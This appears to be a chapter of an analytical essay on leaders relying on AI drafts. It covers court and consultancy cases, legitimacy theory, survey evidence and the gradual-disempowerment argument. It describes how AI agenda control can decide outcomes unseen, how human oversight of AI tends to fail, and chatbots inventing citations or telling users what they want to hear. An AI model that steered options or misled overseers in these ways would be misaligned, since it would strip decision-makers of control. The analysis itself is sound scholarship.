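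*Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026) recounts that a colleague warned Kim that firing the leaders would probably not cancel the payment and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which also said the payment would be difficult to cancel. He kept asking and obtained a strategy for use if negotiations failed. It included taking control of the studio's publishing rights, presenting the dispute to fans as a matter of quality, and preparing legal materials. Krafton followed most of it and then fired the three leaders. Vice Chancellor Will held that Krafton had breached the contract. She reinstated the studio's chief executive, extended the period for earning the payment by the length of his absence, and left any damages to be decided later.

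Kim, who relied on AI, had all three parts of accountability. He knew the risks because both his colleague and the chatbot had pointed them out, he could have stopped, and his company bore the consequences. The main fault was his aim, which he had chosen before ChatGPT drafted anything.

The case also shows that AI can make a leader easier to hold to account. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns executives that their prompts may become evidence, and that legal privilege may not cover those prompts unless the executives were seeking advice from a lawyer. Ascher notes that DOGE's exchange with ChatGPT gave the court unusually plain proof of motive. An unrecorded conversation with a human adviser would not leave such proof. But Kim had deleted some of his chats, so the benefit depends on someone keeping the records.

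### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Leaders often receive AI-drafted work through a consultant. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The department published Deloitte's report in 2025. Tadros and Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that it contained three nonexistent academic references and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Deloitte admitted that it had used AI. The corrected version removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes.

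Neither Deloitte nor the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations caught the errors before publication. According to Accounting Times, Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report attributed invented work to his colleagues, and Paul Karp of the Australian Financial Review broke the story. Correspondence that the department released shows a deputy secretary forwarding a media enquiry to Deloitte and asking for a response by the end of the day.

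Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of the A$439,000 contract, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). Taxpayers therefore still paid the earlier instalments. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for not following "appropriate review and oversight processes". It did not blame the software, and could hardly have done so, since its own staff were supposed to check the report.

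Consequences followed only because an outsider happened to know the literature. Invented references are among the easiest errors to find, because anyone can look them up. If they got past a large consultancy and a government department, a poorly chosen valuation or a missing option would be even more likely to go unnoticed, since no library search would expose it.

### When a human check makes matters worse

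Lawmakers often respond to such risks by requiring a person to oversee the system. The EU's AI Act does this for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

The high-risk list includes systems for hiring, deciding on public benefits, policing and border control, but not for drafting a national strategy. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 would therefore cover an AI system that sorted emergency patients in an epidemic, but not the outlook that persuaded the minister to buy the reserve. The rules for most listed uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission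 proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

Ben Green of the University of Michigan doubts that such rules protect anyone. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to flawed systems. An agency that wants a controversial algorithm can answer its critics by adding a human reviewer. The reviewer misses most of the errors, but the agency and its supplier can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong, so the rule creates in advance what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

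Green would shift the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification.

The evidence on oversight is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Inexperienced radiologists corrected only about a fifth of an AI's wrong ratings, which supports him, but very experienced ones corrected nearly half, and West Point cadets seldom switched to a wrong answer. His argument is also strongest for officials who handle many cases quickly. Green told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Green*). A minister who makes one large decision can spend more time on it, though she won't necessarily do so.

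Green's remedy also has weaknesses. The public and its representatives may be no better than a reviewer at spotting a flawed system, and their approval would give it even more legitimacy. Approval also takes time, during which the agency keeps using its existing methods, which may be worse than the algorithm. Neither objection weakens his demand for evidence that oversight works. By that standard, the health ministry could not present the minister's signature as a safeguard until it had shown that she or her officials catch serious errors in drafts like the one she has been given.

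## When does reliance on an AI draft make a public decision less legitimate?

In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri that he often used AI chatbots for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) gives examples of his questions: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" He used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat, and said other members of his cabinet also used AI in their daily work.

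Simone Fischer-Hübner, a computer scientist at Karlstad University, warned of the security risks. Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI ethics at Umeå University, said that relying on AI for simple things could lead to overconfidence in it, and added, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." PC Gamer's *'We didn't vote for ChatGPT'* collects further reactions from the Swedish press. The consultant Jakob Ohlsson objected that Kristersson was typing his political thoughts into a model owned by a company he does not control. The writer Signe Krantz asked why Kristersson didn't consult his large staff of experts, and warned that chatbots tend to write what they think the user wants. Kristersson's spokesman replied that no security-sensitive information went into the chatbots and that the prime minister used the answers "more as a ballpark". Mathias Sundin, a member of Sweden's AI Commission, thought Kristersson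 had used AI correctly.

The spokesman answered the worry about secrets but not Dignum's remark about voting. Taken literally, her remark would apply equally to the prime minister's economists, whom Swedes didn't vote for either. It is more persuasive if it distinguishes consulting a source from deferring to it. A leader consults a source when he weighs its answer along with everything else he knows, and defers to it when he treats the answer as final because of where it came from. Kristersson described consulting, and asking whether to do the complete opposite is a reasonable way to test a view. Dignum feared that consulting would turn into deferring, which is possible, but the dispute produced no evidence that it had.

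Dignum's objection would stand even if every answer Kristersson received were true. Accuracy was the problem in another case that month, when Sweden's deputy prime minister apologised for a speech containing a quotation that AI had invented (OECD, *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology*, 2025). Checking the quotation would have prevented that embarrassment.

The Trump administration may have deferred to a chatbot when it set tariff rates. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, observers worked out a formula that reproduces the rates, and found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits. The chatbots' answers included a warning that the formula was extremely simplistic. AlgorithmWatch says nobody can prove that officials got the formula from a chatbot. If they did,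 they ignored the warning and left the choice of method to it, although the president had chosen the aim.

### Being right and being in charge

The American philosopher David Estlund gives the best-known argument for why a better decision is not necessarily a legitimate one. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people may be better at identifying them, but he denies that this knowledge gives them a right to rule. For example, a nutritionist may know what your family should eat, but that doesn't give them the authority to decide your meals.

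Estlund reasons that power over others needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. They can also suspect that any group picked for its knowledge has unidentified biases that do more harm than its knowledge does good.

AI forecasting partly weakens this second step. People of any party can check a long public record of scored forecasts, so they have less room to disagree about whether a system is good at short-range questions. No such record exists for judgments about how much a life or a closed school matters. A voter can therefore accept the health minister's 20% chance of an epidemic and still reasonably reject the system's view of what to do about it.

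On Estlund's argument, the minister's authority comes from how she came to office, and she may take advice from anyone, including a machine. Estlund also cares about the quality of decisions, since he defends democracy partly on the ground that its procedures do better than chance. On his view, relying on a draft makes a decision less legitimate only when the draft's recommendation replaces the minister's own decision.

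### Citizens for the aims, experts for the means

Estlund's argument leaves open how much work an official can delegate before she is no longer the one deciding. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano first proposed a division of labour in *The Rule of the Many* (1996), in which citizens choose society's aims and the trade-offs among them, and politicians, officials and experts work out the means. Voters can be in charge without understanding monetary economics, as long as the people who do understand it pursue the aims voters chose.

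Voters need some assurance that this is so. In later work, Christiano argues that overlapping knowledge provides part of it. Civil servants with economic training can follow much of what academic economists do, politicians can follow much of what civil servants tell them, and parties, journalists and interest groups can follow enough to object. No group understands everything, but each can catch some of the mistakes and evasions of the group whose work it follows.

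On this scheme, an AI system that estimates the chance of an epidemic usurps no more authority than a human epidemiologist does. But if the ministry's own analysts can no longer reproduce or question the estimate, the chain of partial understanding breaks at the point nearest the expert, and everyone further along has to take the estimate on trust.

Danaher (2016), in *The threat of algocracy*, built a broader warning on Estlund's model. He uses "algocracy" for a situation in which algorithm-based systems structure and limit people's opportunities to take part in public decisions and to understand them. He thinks the opacity of these systems is at least as serious as the secrecy that worries many critics. Publishing an algorithm in full would end the secrecy, but people might still be unable to follow it. He considers both resisting and accommodating such systems, and expects neither to succeed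 without risking other things people value in public decisions. Resistance, for example, could mean giving up the better results that made the systems attractive.

Danaher wrote before chatbots. A language model produces reasons in plain words that a voter can read. Even if those reasons don't describe how the model reached its recommendation, a voter can judge the argument on its merits. Parliament could debate each line of a written case for a reserve, but it could do much less with a bare 20% from a system that combined hundreds of sources. Danaher's worry therefore applies more strongly to the draft's numbers than to its arguments.

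### The case for deferring

The best argument on the other side is about how decisions affect the public. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by judging for themselves. Other philosophers, including Richard Arneson, judge democracy by its results. If following a system leads to better decisions than the minister's own judgment, it is hard to see why the public should accept worse ones to preserve her independence. Suppose that in 100 decisions like the epidemic reserve, she would choose the better course 60 times by her own judgment and 75 times by following the system. If she relies on her own judgment, the public gets a worse decision in at least 15 of them, and in a health ministry some of those cases will involve deaths.

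Governments already rely on expertise that few voters can follow. Finance ministers build budgets on economists' models, and central banks set interest rates without asking parliament. If relying on opaque advice were enough to make a decision illegitimate, many government decisions made long before AI would be illegitimate too.

This comparison is a good answer to anyone who objects to all AI advice. It supports deference less well, because legislatures openly gave central banks their power, usually with a stated goal such as low inflation, and can take it back. A minister who privately adopts whatever the draft recommends has handed the decision to the AI without authorisation. Parliament could authorise such deference, for example by passing a law that requires the ministry to replenish its stock of masks whenever a system with a proven record puts the risk above a set level. Elected representatives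 would then have chosen both the deference and the level.

Raz's argument also depends on some agreement about what counts as doing better. If everyone wants to prevent as many deaths as possible with a fixed sum, people can tell from a system's results whether it does this well. But results can't settle a disagreement about how much to take from schools to prevent those deaths, because people would first have to agree on which results are better. The case for deferring to the system is therefore strongest for means and weakest for aims, so it matters whether the two can really be separated.

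### Aims inside the estimates

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make a value judgment when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner wrote that people should want far more certainty that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

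Suppose the minister's outlook contains the sentence "The country need not plan for an epidemic." Her threshold for buying the reserve is a 16.7% chance of an epidemic, so acting on the sentence makes sense only if the chance of no epidemic is above 83.3%. If she values the averted loss at 400 million instead of 600 million, the required chance falls to 75%. The draft's forecast implies an 80% chance of no epidemic, so acting on the sentence makes sense if she values the averted loss at 400 million but not if she values it at 600 million. An AI draft that includes the sentence therefore contains a judgment about how much the outcomes matter, though it appears only to estimate how likely they are.

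Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher of science, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. The expert would then supply the 20% and the minister would decide on the purchase, as Christiano's division requires. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that someone who reports 20% has accepted the claim that 20% is the right figure, which also requires deciding whether the evidence is good enough.

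For the epidemic, such decisions include which outbreaks count as serious and how far back to look. Suppose records since 1950 give an estimate of 14% and records since 1900 give 20%. Either period is defensible, but only the second estimate exceeds the minister's threshold of 16.7%. An analyst or a system that picks the longer period to be cautious has made part of her decision for her.

Scoring limits how far values can influence a forecast. A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting an honest probability, so one who shades forecasts upwards out of caution will tend to score worse over many questions. Jeffrey is therefore mostly right about short-range questions with known outcomes, and leaders can treat those estimates as a matter of means. Nobody can use scoring to check an estimate of the harm a reserve would prevent, and hardly anyone can use it to check a single three-year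 forecast. Christiano's division is still useful, but values can influence an estimate more when there are fewer outcomes to check it against.

### Forecasts that change what they describe

Rudner assumes that a forecast does not affect the world. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, disputes this in her 2026 book *Prophecy*, arguing that forecasts are rarely neutral descriptions and often work as instruments of power, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *New book by Dr Carissa Véliz explores the power of prediction*. The claims listed in the University of Oxford's *From Ancient Oracles to AI* include that predictions about people tend to be self-fulfilling, and that a free society needs better preparation rather than more prediction. Harford, who quotes Véliz, is uneasy that the world's most powerful companies would control the forecasting systems.

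A self-fulfilling forecast can be accurate and still do harm. Suppose the ministry publishes the chance of a shortage of masks next winter. If it publishes 10%, hospitals order as usual and the chance is 10%. If it publishes 90%, hospitals rush to buy, suppliers run out, and the chance is 90%. Both forecasts are calibrated once they are public, and both have an expected Brier score of 0.09, so a forecasting leaderboard could not rank one above the other, although patients would be far better off with the first. Whoever chooses between them is choosing how likely a shortage will be, so that person should have the authority to make that decision.

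The effect can occur even if the forecasts are never published. If several governments privately ask similar models whether their neighbours would ban mask exports in an epidemic, and all of them get a high probability, each has a reason to impose its own ban first.

But Véliz's general claim is too broad for epidemics. Some forecasts help prevent what they predict. If a warning of 20% leads people to take precautions that cut the risk to 10%, the forecast will look exaggerated in the records even though the warning worked. Other forecasts, such as whether a virus will jump from animals to people, have no effect on the outcome. Much of her argument concerns predictions about individuals, such as who will repay a loan or do well in a job, where a pessimistic score can take away the person's chance to prove it wrong. Preparation is also less of an alternative to prediction than she suggests,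 because the minister needs some idea of the risk to decide how large a reserve to keep.

### What citizens say they accept

Surveys can show whether people regard AI-assisted decisions as legitimate, but they don't settle whether the decisions are legitimate, because a majority can approve of an unjust procedure or distrust a fair one. Survey results still matter because governments depend on people accepting decisions they dislike.

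Most surveys find that people prefer AI as an adviser. In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) surveyed 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan in November 2024, asking them to rate two uses of AI in politics from 1 (do not support at all) to 5 (support completely).

| Use of AI | Britain, average | Japan, average |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
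| AI or robots taking decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Support for the two uses differs by about 0.7 standard deviations in Britain and 0.24 in Japan. All four averages are below the midpoint of 3, even for AI assistance described in the question as leading to better decisions. Almost half of the British respondents did not support AI assistance at all, and nearly four in five did not support AI taking decisions at all. In both countries, people who trusted their government were more willing to let parliamentarians use AI.

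Surveys that asked other questions have found more support for AI. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?*, based on three British studies, found that people want AI to advise and to carry considerably less weight than politicians, experts or citizens. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of participants would approve of giving AI 25% of the weight in a decision and politicians 75%. Few people could say what a 25% weight would mean in practice. If it meant taking a weighted average, a minister's estimate of 15% and a draft's estimate of 20% would give 16.25%, but a choice between a national reserve and a shared one can't be averaged.

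An "AI mayor" ran more than once in Tama, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, and its support fell to 516 votes in 2022. Most novelty candidates lose, so this is weak evidence about AI, but it is consistent with the surveys.

Experiments are more informative, because researchers randomly vary what people read. Starke and Lünich (2020) asked 572 people about decisions by the European Union. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), participants saw decisions by AI alone as illegitimate but judged AI more favourably when it supported human decision-makers. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, came closer to a real policy choice. They asked 1,205 Germans to judge decisions about where to put wind turbines, made by people either alone or with AI support. They distinguished three kinds of legitimacy: input (whether citizens' views count), throughput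 (whether the procedure is fair and open) and output (whether the results are good).

Participants rated decisions by people alone as slightly more legitimate than AI-supported decisions on input, which concerns whether citizens have a say. This is consistent with Christiano's argument. The researchers detected no difference on the other two measures, and describing energy supply as a security threat had no detectable effect on the comparison. They may have missed small differences, but they would probably have detected a large loss of legitimacy from AI support.

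The largest effects come from *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025). In the study, 1,198 people in Britain read descriptions of tax administration, welfare and bail decisions, handled either by officials or with AI. When the description mentioned only AI's benefits, average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 (0.36 standard deviations). The feeling of losing control over government also rose, by 0.25 standard deviations.

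Other participants read about the same benefits and one of three risks: the government would become dependent on AI, citizens could not effectively challenge its decisions, or nobody could see how it worked. On a scale from 1 to 7, their sense of lost control averaged between 5.36 and 5.43, compared with 4.14 among those who read about officials, a large difference of 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations. Trust fell below the level for officials, and between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted less AI in government.

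Wuttke and colleagues call this "failure by success", since wider use of AI may make the risks more familiar and undo the early gain in trust. Their comparison is somewhat lopsided, because the AI descriptions that included risks named a serious fault, while the main comparison was with a plain account of how officials do the work now. Readers might have felt less in control of human officials too if they had been told that officials can be slow, biased or hard to challenge. The tasks were also routine administration rather than strategy. Even so, the experiment shows that people can be pleased with a service while feeling uneasy about delegating it to AI, so a minister can't treat satisfaction with the results as consent to delegation.

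These attitudes can change. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment in which either a human or an algorithmic manager assigned tasks to more than 1,500 workers. The experience had little effect on their views about AI in government decisions, but factual information shifted those views significantly. AI can also make a decision more acceptable. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 181 people all faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Participants who explored a display of personal experiences of the policies, collected by an AI interviewer, rated the decisions as more legitimate than participants who did not. The AI in that experiment shared citizens' experiences with other citizens, and a draft that a minister reads alone could well have the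 opposite effect on input legitimacy.

None of these experiments tested a case in which a minister adopts an AI-drafted strategy and tells the public how far she relied on it. The closest evidence so far is the German wind-power study, which suggests that openly using AI as support does little to reduce a decision's legitimacy.

### Companies and the people outside them

Much of the case against deference depends on the state's power over people who can't opt out. Shareholders choose to invest, can usually sell, and have accepted that a board will decide for them. So Estlund's objection has little force between directors and shareholders, where the argument from results is strong. If most shareholders want a good return and a system has a better record of choosing investments than an executive does, she serves them by following it. This doesn't take away anyone's vote, though she still has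 legal duties to check what she relies on.

Rudner's argument applies fully to companies, and his drug example is about a product somebody sells. An AI draft that describes a new factory as safe contains a judgment about how much risk to the people living next to it is acceptable. Those neighbors didn't appoint the executives and, unlike shareholders, can't sell their exposure. In such decisions, better returns don't justify deference, because the people who bear the risk don't receive them.

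Employees are in between. They agreed to work for the company, but the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Private Government* (2017) that employers govern workers with powers people would not tolerate from a democratic state, and that the freedom to leave does little to protect workers when leaving is hard. Véliz's point about prediction also applies to employees. If a manager reads in a draft that an employee is likely to resign, and stops training her as a result, she has a new reason to leave. If she does, the company will count the forecast as correct.

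## Could many sensible delegations add up to a loss of human control?

While the health minister decides on her reserve, the treasury, the army, the hospitals and the company that makes the masks may also be handing work to AI. Each decision to delegate could be sensible on its own, but together they could leave people with little influence over what these institutions do. Losing control this way, as AI replaces human work and decisions in many small steps, is called gradual disempowerment. Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out the best-known version of the argument in 2025. It is still mostly theoretical, and its case that people might not notice the loss is stronger than its case that they could not reverse it.

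### The argument in four steps

Kulveit and colleagues contrast their scenario with a sudden takeover. No AI system in it has to seek power. Their argument has four premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, officials and audiences.
2. AI will become able to do more and more of this work, so institutions will need people less.
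3. Competition rewards institutions that replace people with AI, and those that refuse fall behind.
4. People who are no longer needed lose influence, and they find it hard to regain because the institutions they would use to object are changing in the same way.

It follows that people could lose control for good through a series of changes that each seemed reasonable.

A government funded mostly by taxes on a few AI companies has less financial reason to keep its people healthy and educated than one funded by income tax. The fourth premise also depends on institutions influencing one another. For example, voters might try to protect their jobs by law, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend that profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

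In their account of the state, quoted in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique discussed below, Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to turn increasingly to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the law already is. People would remain sovereign in name. Of the seven parts of strategic judgment, a minister would still make the commitment, but AI would supply the question, the options, the estimates, the valuations and the speech. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises the end point as a bureaucratic state run by AI, effective but without democratic participation.

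A leader who relies on AI drafts also stops needing the officials who used to write them. Those officials could warn her, and they could delay an unlawful order or refuse to carry it out. An AI system might refuse too, but whether it does depends on whoever configures it.

The United Arab Emirates has gone further than most governments in using AI advisers. According to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025), an AI system was to join the cabinet and the boards of all federal bodies as an adviser from January 2026. In April 2026, the prime minister announced a two-year transformation in which the government would assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopted AI, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. By September he was describing a system of 32 specialised AI advisers that analyse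 policies and laws and make recommendations, according to the Dubai Media Office. These announcements don't show how often ministers follow the advice, but they do show that pressure to delegate can come from a superior as well as from a rival. A minister assessed on how quickly she adopts AI has a reason to delegate even where she has doubts.

### Counting the groups that can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for RAND by Moon and Boudreaux (2026), offers a way to measure such changes using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member. The study proposes tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how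 many people and AI systems they contain.

A hypothetical committee (not from RAND) illustrates what these measures detect. It has five members and decides by majority, so any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, and there are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems take over seats.

| Seats held by AI | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
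|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With two AI seats, people still hold a majority, but they can win without AI support only if all three of them agree. A minimal coalition has three members in every row, so someone who tracked only its size would see no change.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which people lose power. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part. If the committee abolished two seats instead of giving them to AI, any two of the remaining three members could decide, and the number of minimal coalitions would fall from ten to three. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power of their own, as in the table. In AI agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

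At least one board has already given an AI system a vote. In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented an AI system called SKAI as a board member with voting rights, according to its *First in the Region* (2025). The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* reports that he later chaired the first meeting in which SKAI took part. The fund's current list, *Board of Directors*, names seven people and SKAI.

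If each of the eight has one vote and decisions need a simple majority, a proposal needs five votes to pass. Without SKAI, four of the seven people would be enough. With SKAI voting, those four need a fifth vote, so SKAI's vote decides the outcome whenever the people split four to three in favor. A casting vote for the chairman would reduce this power, but SKAI's seat could still matter more than its one-eighth share of the votes suggests.

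The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. An AI system that settled everything by itself would fit this description, but so would a human dictator, or five people who had to agree unanimously, because the only decisive coalition would be all five of them. Whether the end state is alarming therefore depends on who belongs to the coalition.

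For high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure, Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in decisive coalitions. In the committee with two AI seats, requiring at least two people to support any decision would rule out the three coalitions made up of one person and both AI systems, leaving the other seven. But the rule would also stop the committee from acting when both AI systems and one person are right and the other two people are wrong.

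Counting seats doesn't show who votes as the AI recommends. If one of the three people on the committee always agrees with the two AI systems, those systems control three of the five votes, though the table still lists three human members. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, therefore suggests looking for warning signs elsewhere, including in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks one system handles.

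A falling override rate is hard to interpret. If a system's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, a reviewer who catches every error will override 2% of its drafts instead of 10%, but a reviewer who has stopped reading could produce the same trend. Boudreaux says he and his colleagues are developing audits to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making. The published model is a proposal for what to measure and does not show that people have lost power.

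### Choosing the winner without a vote

Boudreaux considers agenda control the subtlest pathway because people never learn about the options an AI system leaves out. One example is the concern that AI could frame intelligence problems before analysts see them. Voting theory shows that the agenda can strongly affect the outcome even when people cast every vote and no option is missing.

In another invented example, the health minister and two colleagues must choose between a national reserve (A), a reserve shared with neighbouring countries (B) and a supply contract with a manufacturer (C). They rank them differently:

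| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health minister | A | B | C |
| Finance minister | B | C | A |
| Foreign minister | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every option loses to one of the others. An AI system that writes the agenda can have them vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third. Whichever option enters last wins by two votes to one. For example, if they start with A and B, A wins, and C then beats A.

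Tactical voting can change the result, but the order of the votes still determines it. If the first vote is between A and B, the health minister can foresee that A would lose to C, her last choice, so she can vote for B, which then beats C.

Leaving out an option has a similar effect. If an AI draft omits C, A wins; if it omits A, B wins; and if it omits B, C wins. RAND's participation thresholds wouldn't help, because people already cast every vote.

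Such circular preferences may be uncommon. If one option would beat each of the others in a direct vote, and everyone votes sincerely, the order of the votes doesn't change the result, although leaving that option off the agenda still would. Human advisers who set agendas have this power too, but a single AI model could write the agenda for every ministry, and a tendency too slight to notice in one ministry could influence decisions in all of them.

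### Disempowerment in real conversations

The first large study of disempowerment in everyday AI use covers individuals rather than institutions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They consider people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

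Conversations rarely reveal what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A chatbot could distort a user's beliefs by confirming her delusion, her value judgments by regularly telling her who is right and wrong, and her actions by scripting her messages to a partner. One AI model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe.

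| Measure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential, society and culture | About 5% |
| Moderate or severe potential, software development | Under 1% |

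The highest rate is about one conversation in 1,300, which would be 76,000 a day out of 100 million. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer, but each type occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

Sharma's team also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowering potential became more common, especially after May 2025. The researchers can't say why, since the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with disempowering potential, but less often when they had acted on the advice and showed signs of regret. A ministry that asks its officials whether they like their AI drafts may therefore learn little about whether the drafts are displacing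 their judgment.

The rates are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one step of a human's, but the scale has only four steps. The model could rate a moderate case "severe" and still be within one step, and the top row of the table counts only severe cases. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they usually couldn't see what users did next. The study covers one company's product, and some of the researchers work for that company. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked with Kulveit on the original argument.

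The study's relevance to leaders is more fundamentally limited because it covers conversations that lead people away from the truth or their own values, whereas gradual disempowerment could result from delegations that each go well. If the minister accepts an accurate draft that reflects her values, Sharma and colleagues would find no disempowerment, but RAND's measures might still show that AI had chosen her options. So the low rates don't refute the theory, nor does the rising trend confirm it.

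Sharma and colleagues do suggest a connection. They expect people working with AI assistants to outcompete people working alone before autonomous AI systems compete with anyone. If the assistants make their users more productive but also distort their judgment, competition would spread the distortion.

### Harmless delegation and neglectful rulers

People often hand over tasks without losing control of their lives. Sharma and colleagues don't count deference or the loss of a skill as disempowering in itself. In their example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered.

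Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, also define delegation strictly, as adopting an AI's recommendation or framing in a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought. Asking for background information doesn't count, and neither would the Swedish prime minister's second opinions if he weighed them against other advice. They find that existing research does not establish that such delegation is widespread, because most studies measure what people intend or report rather than what they do. They add that AI advice can improve poor decisions and give people access to expertise they could not otherwise afford.

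This is a good answer to anyone who treats every AI draft as a step towards losing control, but it is weaker evidence that many delegations together are harmless, because their effects may all push in the same direction. Suppose 100 regional health authorities ask similar models how to divide their budgets, and the models' advice slightly favours treatment over prevention. Each authority might move 2% of its money to treatment, so 2% of national spending would move there without anyone having decided that it should. Without the models, some authorities would have leaned towards treatment and others towards prevention. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that varied models and sceptical users could weaken this effect.

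Another objection is that human rulers have often neglected the public even when they depended on its labour. Slave economies, for example, depended on enslaved people but did not serve their interests. Being needed is therefore not enough to give people influence, which weakens the first premise. Replacing an official with AI is also not always a loss, since a system that handled benefit claims fairly would serve claimants better than a corrupt office does.

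But when people have forced rulers to change course, they have often done it by striking, refusing to fight or voting. If AI can do the work and the fighting, strikes and refusals to fight lose much of their force, and people depend more on voting. The history of neglectful rulers is therefore a reason both to doubt that institutions serve people well today and to worry about what rulers would do if they needed people even less.

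### Loyal advisers and a powerful few

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, contains the most detailed critique of Kulveit's argument. It asks how the heads of leading states and AI companies could lose control if they had truthful, highly capable AI advisers. The advisers would warn them, and the leaders would be few enough to agree on a response. People who own shares and property would still have an income if nobody earned wages, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings.

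According to the notes, a small group of people would probably end up with most of the power. Everyone could also lose control even after developers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend. The notes include a guess that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This argument is persuasive about the most powerful leaders, but it implies that much of the concern about everyone else losing control is justified. Voters lose influence when it passes to a few owners and officials, even though those people are human. Giving every citizen a loyal AI adviser would help, but governments and large companies could afford more powerful ones.

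Truthful advisers also help only leaders who want the truth. In the notes' attempt to strengthen Kulveit's scenario, people come to prefer AI systems that play down long-term risks. This is more plausible because users have approved of disempowering conversations with Claude, although consumers seeking comfort about a relationship may behave differently from a president with a staff.

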